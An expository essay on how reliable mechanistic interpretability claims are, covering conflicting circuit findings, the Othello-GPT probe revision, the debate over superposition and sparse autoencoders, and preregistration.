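The most common claim was a distributed circuit in the early layers (41.1%), followed by a sparse circuit in the late layers (28.5%). Mahale says these contradict each other, but they may differ only in level of detail. In the circuit Wang and colleagues described, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other name. A small circuit might include only the last step, while a large one includes the early steps too.

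This reply doesn't work for the 27.1%, which compares only circuits of the same size. It is better than the figure for random circuits, so the methods do reveal something about the network. But two analysts would still place the same behaviour in different parts of the model more than a quarter of the time. All these disagreements involve circuits with at most 2,000 connections, since every circuit with 5,000 or 10,000 led to the same claim.

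Many of the circuits were also poor. A third had only ten connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of the examples right, while guessing between two names would get 50%. Few researchers would publish such a circuit as an explanation. The study covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a replication on Pythia-160m.

### Different circuits, same computation

Disagreement between circuits would matter less if the circuits were versions of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five words followed by a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word.

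The researchers drew the words from four bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed condition. They used an automated method that tests connections one at a time and removes those that hardly affect the output. With three fresh sets of words for each condition and model, they obtained 75 circuits.

In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands shared on average only 37% of their combined connections. But circuits from the same band shared only 38.5%, so most of the difference came from running the method again. Without this second comparison, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

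To test whether the remaining differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, the shared core, and added those found in only one. If the added connections were specialised for rare words, for example, they should have helped mostly with rare words. But the gain in accuracy on the other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked. The core contained most of the previous token and induction heads expected to do the copying.

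A method that never detects a difference would also find none here, so the study included a control. The control used small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt, or answer from a memorised table. Ablations confirmed that the rules depended on different components in six of the models. In those six, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

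This is good evidence that the Pythia models don't have separate mechanisms for rare and common words. Another of the paper's tests provides weaker evidence. In the four larger models, copying the internal state at the last position from one band's prompt to another's made the model give the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But this worked best towards the end of the network, where the state may already contain the answer, whichever mechanism produced it.

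Mahale replies that the circuits in GPT-2 small do not behave alike. If they were versions of one mechanism, they should fail on the same sentences, but agreement in which examples they got right was barely above chance (a kappa of 0.015). Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among large circuits that were right 95% of the time. This is a good argument when the circuits were tested on the same sentences, but some of the settings changed the sentences, and low agreement means little for circuits tested on different ones.

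The two studies are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the main method fixed, varied the words, and used circuits that mostly kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the method and included circuits that could hardly do the task. One method could plausibly keep finding variants of the same mechanism while different methods find different parts of it, or things that are not mechanisms at all.

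In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits for the same task by penalising a discovery method for reusing connections it had already selected. In GPT-2, the method found two circuits for the indirect object task, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96. Each circuit chose the right name every time when run alone. The researchers conclude that several separate mechanisms are active in the normal model.

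Their other results make it doubtful that the two circuits are independent mechanisms. Removing the first circuit from the model reduced accuracy to 46.2%, although more than 90% of the second circuit's connections remained. An independent mechanism should have kept working. The connections that the circuits share may be the important ones. After 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone produced the right name more than 90% of the time. The other connections seem to be interchangeable.

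Chen and colleagues object that even the core is dispensable. They reduced it to three connections that still reached 86.7%, then searched for circuits without them. No circuit they found exceeded 80% on the whole task, but they did find good circuits for each of the two possible name orders separately. So the core is dispensable for each name order, but no one has shown that it is dispensable for the whole task.

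### Adding a criterion

One response is to place more restrictions on explanations, such as requiring them to use the fewest possible parts. The best argument for this is that no statistical method identifies anything without assumptions. Requiring mappings to be linear is such an assumption, and it prevents interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from becoming trivial. Researchers can also test a restriction on null models, where a good restriction should make false explanations fail.

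Minimality is less useful for choosing between explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* reports that sparsity could not single out one explanation in the networks it studied, and questions whether a completely different candidate should be rejected because it has one extra node.

The smallest circuit may also work differently from the model. The three connections that Chen and colleagues found run from the input through the first MLP to one attention head and on to the output. Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the names it attends to. In the tiny circuit, the head receives no information about where to attend. It may therefore lower every name's score according to how often the name occurs, which would favour the one that occurs only once. The name movers in the full model do not work this way. Choosing the smallest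 circuit, like assuming that *b* is zero, can give a unique answer that is wrong.

### Asking more of the network

A better response, where possible, is to find an experiment for which the rival explanations predict different results. Two explanations of an XOR network can both reach a perfect IIA because each makes predictions only about its own neurons. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that causal abstraction, fully applied, is stricter because it requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving anything out. Someone who claims that the network uses OR and AND would then also have to predict what happens when someone with a rival explanation overwrites the neurons that supposedly hold "only *a*".

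Errors can also help distinguish between competing explanations, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, because circuits that give the same outputs whenever the model succeeds may give different outputs when it fails. Transfer tests can help too. In those by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the apparent number of mechanisms fell from several to one.

Running more experiments adds evidence, whereas a new criterion only adds a rule for choosing between explanations. But the theorem by Sutter and colleagues covers interventions on every variable of the algorithm, so more interventions of that kind can't help if the mapping is unrestricted. The number of possible experiments also grows very quickly with the size of the network, and each experiment depends on its own identifying assumptions.

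### Reporting what the surviving explanations share

Researchers who can't eliminate all but one explanation can still report what the remaining ones agree on. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) gives an example from transformers trained to predict the next step of a proof. The exact connections in a circuit changed with the researchers' choices, and the overlap sometimes fell to the level of a random baseline. The set of attention heads in the circuit remained stable, so a claim about which heads matter would still hold when the method changed.

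Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a circuit-finding method at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. For official documents, Mahale proposes listing the defensible settings and filing a claim only if a large enough share of them support it. With a tolerance of 20%, a claim about GPT-2 small would have needed support from 80% of the settings that gave a claim, but the most common claim had only 41.1%. A regulator could apply this rule without knowing which setting is correct.

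The share of settings that support an explanation isn't the probability that it is true, because adding five slight variations of one method would count that method five more times. In Mahale's study, 52% of the claims came from one of the four performance measures. All the methods could also have the same flaw, and the surviving explanations include only those that somebody thought of.

### Accepting several explanations

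Chen and colleagues prefer to treat each circuit as one valid realisation of the task among many. They are right if the network is redundant. If either of two cables could hold up a bridge alone, a complete explanation of why the bridge stands would mention both. Researchers can test for redundancy in a network by removing one pathway and checking whether the other is enough for the task, a test that the two GPT-2 circuits failed.

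Several explanations can be acceptable if they answer different questions. An engineer who wants to speed up a model and a linguist who wants to know whether it uses grammar may reasonably divide it into different parts. But two explanations can't both be right if they make conflicting claims about the same neurons, such as when overwriting those neurons would change the output according to one explanation but not the other.

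### Truth or usefulness

The most radical response is to stop asking which explanation is true. Van Fraassen argued in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that science aims at theories that are correct about everything observable. On his view, accepting a theory means believing only that it is correct about what is observable, and one can remain neutral about the rest. Realists reply that science also aims at truth about the unobservable, and often achieves it.

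*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes mechanistic interpretability as a kind of realism, because the field looks for the one true algorithm. The paper takes a pragmatic view and treats explanations as models that help people predict and control a network. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team also announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by measurable progress on chosen tasks.

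The pragmatic view is strongest when two explanations agree about every activation and every intervention. Researchers can observe all of these in a neural network, so an explanation that gets them right has passed a much harder test than any theory of the brain has. It is unclear what else a realist would want to know, or how anyone could find out.

Most actual disputes involve factual questions with practical consequences. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests that the dispute about patching along a single direction was resolved once people made their goals clear, but whether the patched MLP normally carries the signal is a factual question. The answer matters to someone who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way on unfamiliar inputs, because they need to know which route the model actually takes.

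Pragmatists still need demanding tests, because an explanation that fits all the existing data can be useless on new data. The mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained worked perfectly on familiar names but failed on unfamiliar ones. A pragmatist can reject them for that reason, without deciding which algorithm the network uses.

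## When an explanation should be revised or withdrawn

The mappings that Sutter and colleagues trained failed on unfamiliar names. This failure is evidence that at least one of the algorithm, the mapping from its variables to the network, and the choice of training names was wrong, but the low score doesn't show which. Researchers have the same problem whenever a mechanistic prediction fails, and they have to decide what to give up.

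### What a failed prediction refutes

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in 1906. A hypothesis H rarely implies an observation O by itself. It does so only with the help of auxiliary assumptions, A₁, A₂ and so on, about the instruments and the conditions of the experiment. If H and the assumptions together imply O, and O doesn't happen, all that follows is

not (H and A₁ and A₂ and …)

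At least one claim in the bundle is false, but it could be any of them. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He held that people could keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough of their other beliefs. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem-Quine thesis.

Interpretability experiments depend on many auxiliary assumptions. When the indirect object circuit retained only 22% of the logit difference under strict causal scrubbing, a defender could have blamed the replacement activations, or the decision to test paths instead of heads, and continued to accept the circuit as the explanation.

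Logic permits all of these choices, but they needn't be equally plausible. Suppose a researcher gives H a probability of 0.9 and a single assumption A a probability of 0.6, independently of H. A prediction that follows from H and A together then fails. If the failure was equally likely in the three remaining cases, their starting probabilities determine how to divide the blame:

- H true and A false: 0.36
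- H false and A true: 0.06
- both false: 0.04

These add up to 0.46, so the probability of H falls only to 0.36/0.46, or 0.78, and the probability of A falls to 0.06/0.46, or 0.13. If the researcher had checked A beforehand and raised its probability to 0.99, the same failure would have reduced the probability of H from 0.9 to about 0.08. A failed prediction is therefore much stronger evidence against a mechanism if researchers have already tested their auxiliary assumptions.

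### Repairs that predict something new

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists protect their central ideas by adjusting auxiliary assumptions, and in 1970 he proposed a way to judge the adjustments. He called an adjustment progressive if it makes new predictions and at least some of them come true, and a series of adjustments degenerating if it only accommodates failures after the fact.

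In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. He predicted where an unknown planet would be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He later proposed another planet, Vulcan, near the Sun to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both repairs added an unknown planet to save Newton's theory, so only testing their predictions could distinguish them.

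Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos set no time limit. A degenerating programme may always recover, so scientists cannot use the test to decide when to give up. Lakatos conceded that they may reasonably persist with such a programme if they are open about its record. But the test can still help to judge a single repair. For example, McCracken and colleagues loosened "coset" to "approximate coset". The change could have been a mere excuse, but it earned some credit because it led to a result about how many frequencies a network needs, and the trained networks used about that many.

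### Ways to take back a claim

A journal retracts a paper when its findings are unreliable because of serious error or misconduct. It publishes an erratum when a mistake leaves the main findings intact. Authors can also withdraw a preprint, or they can withdraw a conference submission, sometimes only because they expect a rejection. Authors revise a claim when they change their position in a new version or a later work. Evidence refutes a claim when it shows that the claim is false, even if its authors disagree or nobody changes the original paper.

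Retracting a paper means readers should not rely on its findings, whereas a revision or refutation may leave every measurement in place and change only what people infer from the measurements. The best-known revision in mechanistic interpretability changed only the inference.

### Othello-GPT

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. The players take turns placing black or white discs, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as A4 and H6, without the rules or any description of the board. The model learned to predict a legal next move, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for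 an untrained model.

One rival explanation was that the model had memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another model on data with no games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time, which memorisation could not explain.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their 27% error rate on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, and about 26% of the time on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that any internal board "does not have a simple linear form". To test whether the model used the board, they altered the model's activations until the nonlinear probe read one square differently. The model then predicted moves that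 were legal on the altered board.

The failed linear probe had jointly tested the assumptions that the model represents the board, that it does so linearly, and that it classifies discs as black or white. Li and colleagues dropped the assumption of linearity. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead dropped the assumption about colour and trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of the player to move.

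| Probe | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 99.6% |

The change of labels matters because a disc is black if either it is black's turn or the disc belongs to the opponent, but not both. This is the XOR function, which no linear probe can compute from those two facts. A linear probe could still recognise empty squares. About 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that recognised all of these and guessed the colours of the rest would be right about 76% of the time, close to the 75% that the linear colour probes achieved.

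The repair passed Lakatos's test, which was needed to rule out an ad hoc fix because a researcher who tries enough labels may find some that fit a linear probe. If "mine" and "yours" are directions that the model uses, adding one of them to the activations should change how the model treats a square. Without intervention, the model's predictions averaged 2.72 errors when judged against the altered board. Adding a direction reduced this to 0.10, close to the 0.12 that Li and colleagues achieved with a more complicated method. The new account also implied that adding the "empty" direction should erase a disc, which the earlier team had not tried. Doing so reduced the average from 2.73 errors to 0.02.

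Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict the earlier ones. That is true of the measurements and of the main claim that the model represents the board and uses it. But the earlier paper's abstract also reported a "nonlinear internal representation", and the later results overturned that description. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers, so the revision came partly from the original team.

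The board representation doesn't account for everything the model does, either. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler circuits may be enough near the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so the model probably uses both the board and simpler circuits.

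Later work has supported the part of the claim that was kept. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and report that all seven learned the board layout, with accuracies of up to 99% and very similar board features. This makes it unlikely that the board representation was peculiar to one network. The best evidence that a model *uses* its board representation still comes from the interventions on the original Othello-GPT.

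### Superposition

The second case concerns a hypothesis that supported a research programme. Neurons often respond to things with no obvious connection, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks can learn to do this if the features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

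We can see why sparsity matters by fitting five features into two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activation extends in its direction. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, it reads as 1, its two neighbours read as 0.31, and the other two read as −0.81. A threshold just above 0.31 removes the false readings. But if features 1 and 3 are active together, feature 2, which lies between them, reads as 0.62 although it is inactive, and features 1 and 3 read as only 0.19. The scheme works only if such pairs are rarely active together.

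If language models do this on a large scale, individual neurons are poor units of explanation, and researchers first have to recover the features. Sparse autoencoders are designed to do that, using dictionaries that usually contain many more features than the activations have dimensions. Anthropic applied them first to a one-layer model and then, in 2024, to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

Polysemantic neurons have possible explanations other than superposition. Victor Lecomte and colleagues argued in 2023 that random starting weights can cause features to share a neuron by accident, even when there are enough neurons for all of them. A fault in the architecture could prevent the later layers from learning well. Or the neuron could have a single function that researchers failed to recognise. A mixed list of inputs fits all of these explanations about as well as it fits superposition.

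### Pressure on sparse autoencoders

If autoencoders recover a network's real features, a larger dictionary should add missing features and leave the others alone. Patrick Leask and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by inserting features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Others could only replace features it already had.

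Leask and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and this broke many features into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So the larger dictionary's features could be divided further, and no dictionary size gave a uniquely correct list of features. They suggested choosing a size to suit the task.

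Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that autoencoders had also done poorly on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompt it had not been trained on. A probe that used about 20 autoencoder features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably discarded relevant information. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though it did not call the method useless.

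Bushnaq (2024) had already warned about lost information in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders into a language model usually reduced its performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Reporting loss on a linear scale can make this drop in performance look small. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, because improvements take much more computing power as a model gets better.

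The features also depend on the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a refusal feature found with chat data did not carry over to ordinary web text.

The Duhem-Quine problem makes it hard to say which assumption such failures refute. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained autoencoders on one copy of Pythia-70m and applied them to copies trained from other random starts. The reconstructions were worse than predicting the average activation. When McCann first rotated the second copy's activations to match the first copy's, the autoencoder worked almost as well as on its own model. The original failure therefore refuted the assumption that the copies used the same coordinates, rather than the assumption that they had learned similar features.

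The same caution applies to the DeepMind result. It counts against a combination of assumptions and methods, including superposition, linear features, the training objective and the choice of data. The superposition hypothesis could be true and the autoencoders too crude to recover the features. To test superposition itself, researchers have to examine the neurons again.

### The return to neurons

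In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding evidence for superposition. That evidence was a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2020, in which InceptionV1 appeared to spread a car feature over a set of unrelated dog neurons. They assumed that later neurons read the combination to recover the car. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

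Cammarata blames the polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 mainly on an architecture that made its later layers learn badly, and on weak tools for inspecting them. Almost no neurons in the last layer were interpretable when first studied. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were. If a shortage of neurons had caused the polysemanticity, it should have persisted in a network of the same size.

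Cammarata also trained versions of the network over a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition implies that a smaller network should pack more unrelated features into each neuron. Instead, neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car.

The evidence from language models is less direct. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually acquires related uses. For example, one neuron responded first to the letters "iy", later to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself",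 which doesn't contain "iy".

This explanation is easy to vary because people who look for a connection between two inputs will often find one. Asking the same judges to connect randomly paired concepts would show how serious the problem is. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were truly polysemantic. Written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison was with random text, and even a wrong label such as "drinks" could do well against passages about tax law. A harder test replaced a neuron's activity with a simulation based on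 its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from ablating the neuron as the best possible repair of this kind could.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that these sparsity figures come from one model, and measured 23 others. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The share fell with size, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Someone who wants to explain a single prediction would therefore have much more to read in a larger model, even if every neuron were clear.

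*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John".

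They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the claim that neurons are hopelessly mixed, but it doesn't show that each neuron fires in only one kind of context. They also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact usually represent related concepts. Making a model get a fact wrong typically required changing many neurons, so knowing what each neuron does is only part of an explanation.

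Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. DeepMind had found a similar shortfall for autoencoders. But the neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and they need no training of their own.

### What is left of superposition

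Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running total that all components add to, but not in the neurons inside MLPs. The running total needs more compression because, in GPT-2 small, all 12 MLPs add to it, and each has four times as many hidden neurons as the running total has dimensions. Superposition everywhere would also produce too much interference of the kind in the pentagon example. If this is right, evidence that MLP neurons lack superposition is compatible with superposition in the running total, where many researchers train their autoencoders.

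| Claim | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A large enough autoencoder finds the one correct list of features | Refuted for the autoencoders tested | Small dictionaries miss features and large ones split them |
| The car circuit in InceptionV1 is an example of superposition | Probably false | Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads the combination |
| Most neurons mix unrelated concepts | Weakened | Neurons often have one main role, especially when judged by their outputs |
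| Autoencoder features are good detectors for practical use | Weakened | Simple linear probes detected harmful intent better |
| Networks can represent more features than they have dimensions | Stands | Small networks learn to do it |
| Language models do this in the running total | Unsettled | The studies of MLP neurons do not test it |
| Autoencoders can suggest features that affect behaviour | Stands | Amplifying a coffee feature changed a model's answers |

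The results on random networks further limit what researchers can infer from a good label for an autoencoder feature, but they don't affect the evidence from interventions such as the one on the coffee feature.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Tom Henighan compared the superposition hypothesis to the caloric theory, which held that heat is a fluid. Sadi Carnot used that false theory in 1824 to work out the cycle that still underlies the theory of heat engines. Henighan wrote that superposition "may very well be" disproven and could still lead to lasting results. This is a good reason to keep using a doubtful hypothesis, though not to believe it.

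### Corrections on the record

None of these disputes involved a formal retraction, and no mechanistic interpretability paper is well known for having been retracted. This is hardly any evidence that the findings are reliable, because we would expect few retractions whether the field's claims were mostly true or mostly false. Much of the work appears as preprints and blog posts, which have no journal editor to retract them. Anthropic asks readers to treat its updates like comments from a colleague at a lab meeting. Most of the disputes are also about what a result means, and retraction would be the wrong response to those.

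Corrections by authors are easier to find. Anthropic changed how it trained autoencoders within a year of its first major paper on them. With large dictionaries, the old method often produced many features that never activated and many that were nearly identical. It penalised a feature's activation and fixed the length of its direction at one. Without that limit, an autoencoder could have reduced the penalty by shrinking an activation from 2 to 0.2 and making the direction ten times as long, with the same effect on the reconstruction. The new method allows any length but multiplies the penalty by it, so this rescaling no longer changes the penalty. With this change, fewer than 1% of features were inactive at the end of training, and dictionaries with millions of features worked without problems. The team noted that it had aimed only to lower the training loss, which was not its ultimate goal.

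In the same update, the team gave up on SoLU, an activation function it had designed to make neurons easier to interpret. The researchers had already suspected that SoLU made some features clearer while hiding others, and now wrote that it "wasn't the right approach." Cammarata's change of mind about the car circuit, six years after the original paper, is a third correction and the most consequential, because researchers had stopped studying neurons partly because of that circuit.

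### Thresholds set in advance

Lee and colleagues propose that interpretability claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Suppose that every doctor in a data set is male and a neuron fires on all of them. It could represent doctors or men, and only inputs outside that data set can show which. Anyone who claims that the neuron represents doctors should therefore state in advance how it will respond to a man who is not a doctor.

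In preregistration, researchers record their hypothesis, analysis and threshold for success before they see the results. They then can't blame an auxiliary assumption or lower the threshold without anyone noticing. Mahale preregistered the study of thousands of analyses of GPT-2 small.

McCann's study shows the value and the limits of such thresholds. It set four for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One limited how far the explanation's predictions could differ from the model's. The actual difference was 1.74 times the limit, so McCann reported a failure, where a less strict paper might have described a close match.

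Another threshold required a correlation of at least 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of changing each component. The planned prediction method failed, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. McCann replaced it with a method whose predictions are mathematically guaranteed to equal the measured effects, apart from rounding. The correlation then rose above 0.9995, but the test could no longer fail, and McCann says openly that passing it was meaningless. Between separately trained networks, where the comparison could fail, the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69.

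McCann credits the thresholds with three of the project's most useful results, including the discovery that the networks' coordinates differ by a rotation. This is one researcher's assessment of one project, and other fields offer better evidence. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US health institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became standard, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of those whose plans a journal had reviewed and accepted in advance.

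Neither comparison was a randomised experiment. Medical treatments and trial methods also changed around 2000, and psychologists may choose advance review for riskier hypotheses. But the large differences suggest that flexible analysis had produced many of the positive results. The thousands of defensible settings in Mahale's study show that interpretability researchers have at least as much flexibility.

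### Shared records of claims

Preregistration doesn't help readers who come across a claim years later. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* cited the matrix-multiplication account of the permutation networks as established, two years after other teams had challenged it. Even a formal retraction may go unnoticed. Jodi Schneider and colleagues studied citations of a clinical trial retracted for falsified data. They found in 2020 that 96% of the later citations they could examine did not mention the retraction.

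A shared record could give each claim its own entry, listing the model, the inputs, the assumptions, the result that would refute the claim and its current status. For Othello-GPT, the claim that the model uses an internal representation of the board would be separate from the claim that this representation is nonlinear, so refuting the second would not refute the first. Mahale's proposal, which is meant for regulators, would do part of this by having companies list all defensible settings when they file a claim about a circuit.

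There is no good evidence yet that such a record would improve interpretability research. Someone would have to update it and decide when a claim counts as refuted, and researchers would often disagree, as they do about superposition. An entry could still list the failed predictions and the assumption each side blames, which would help the next team decide what to test.
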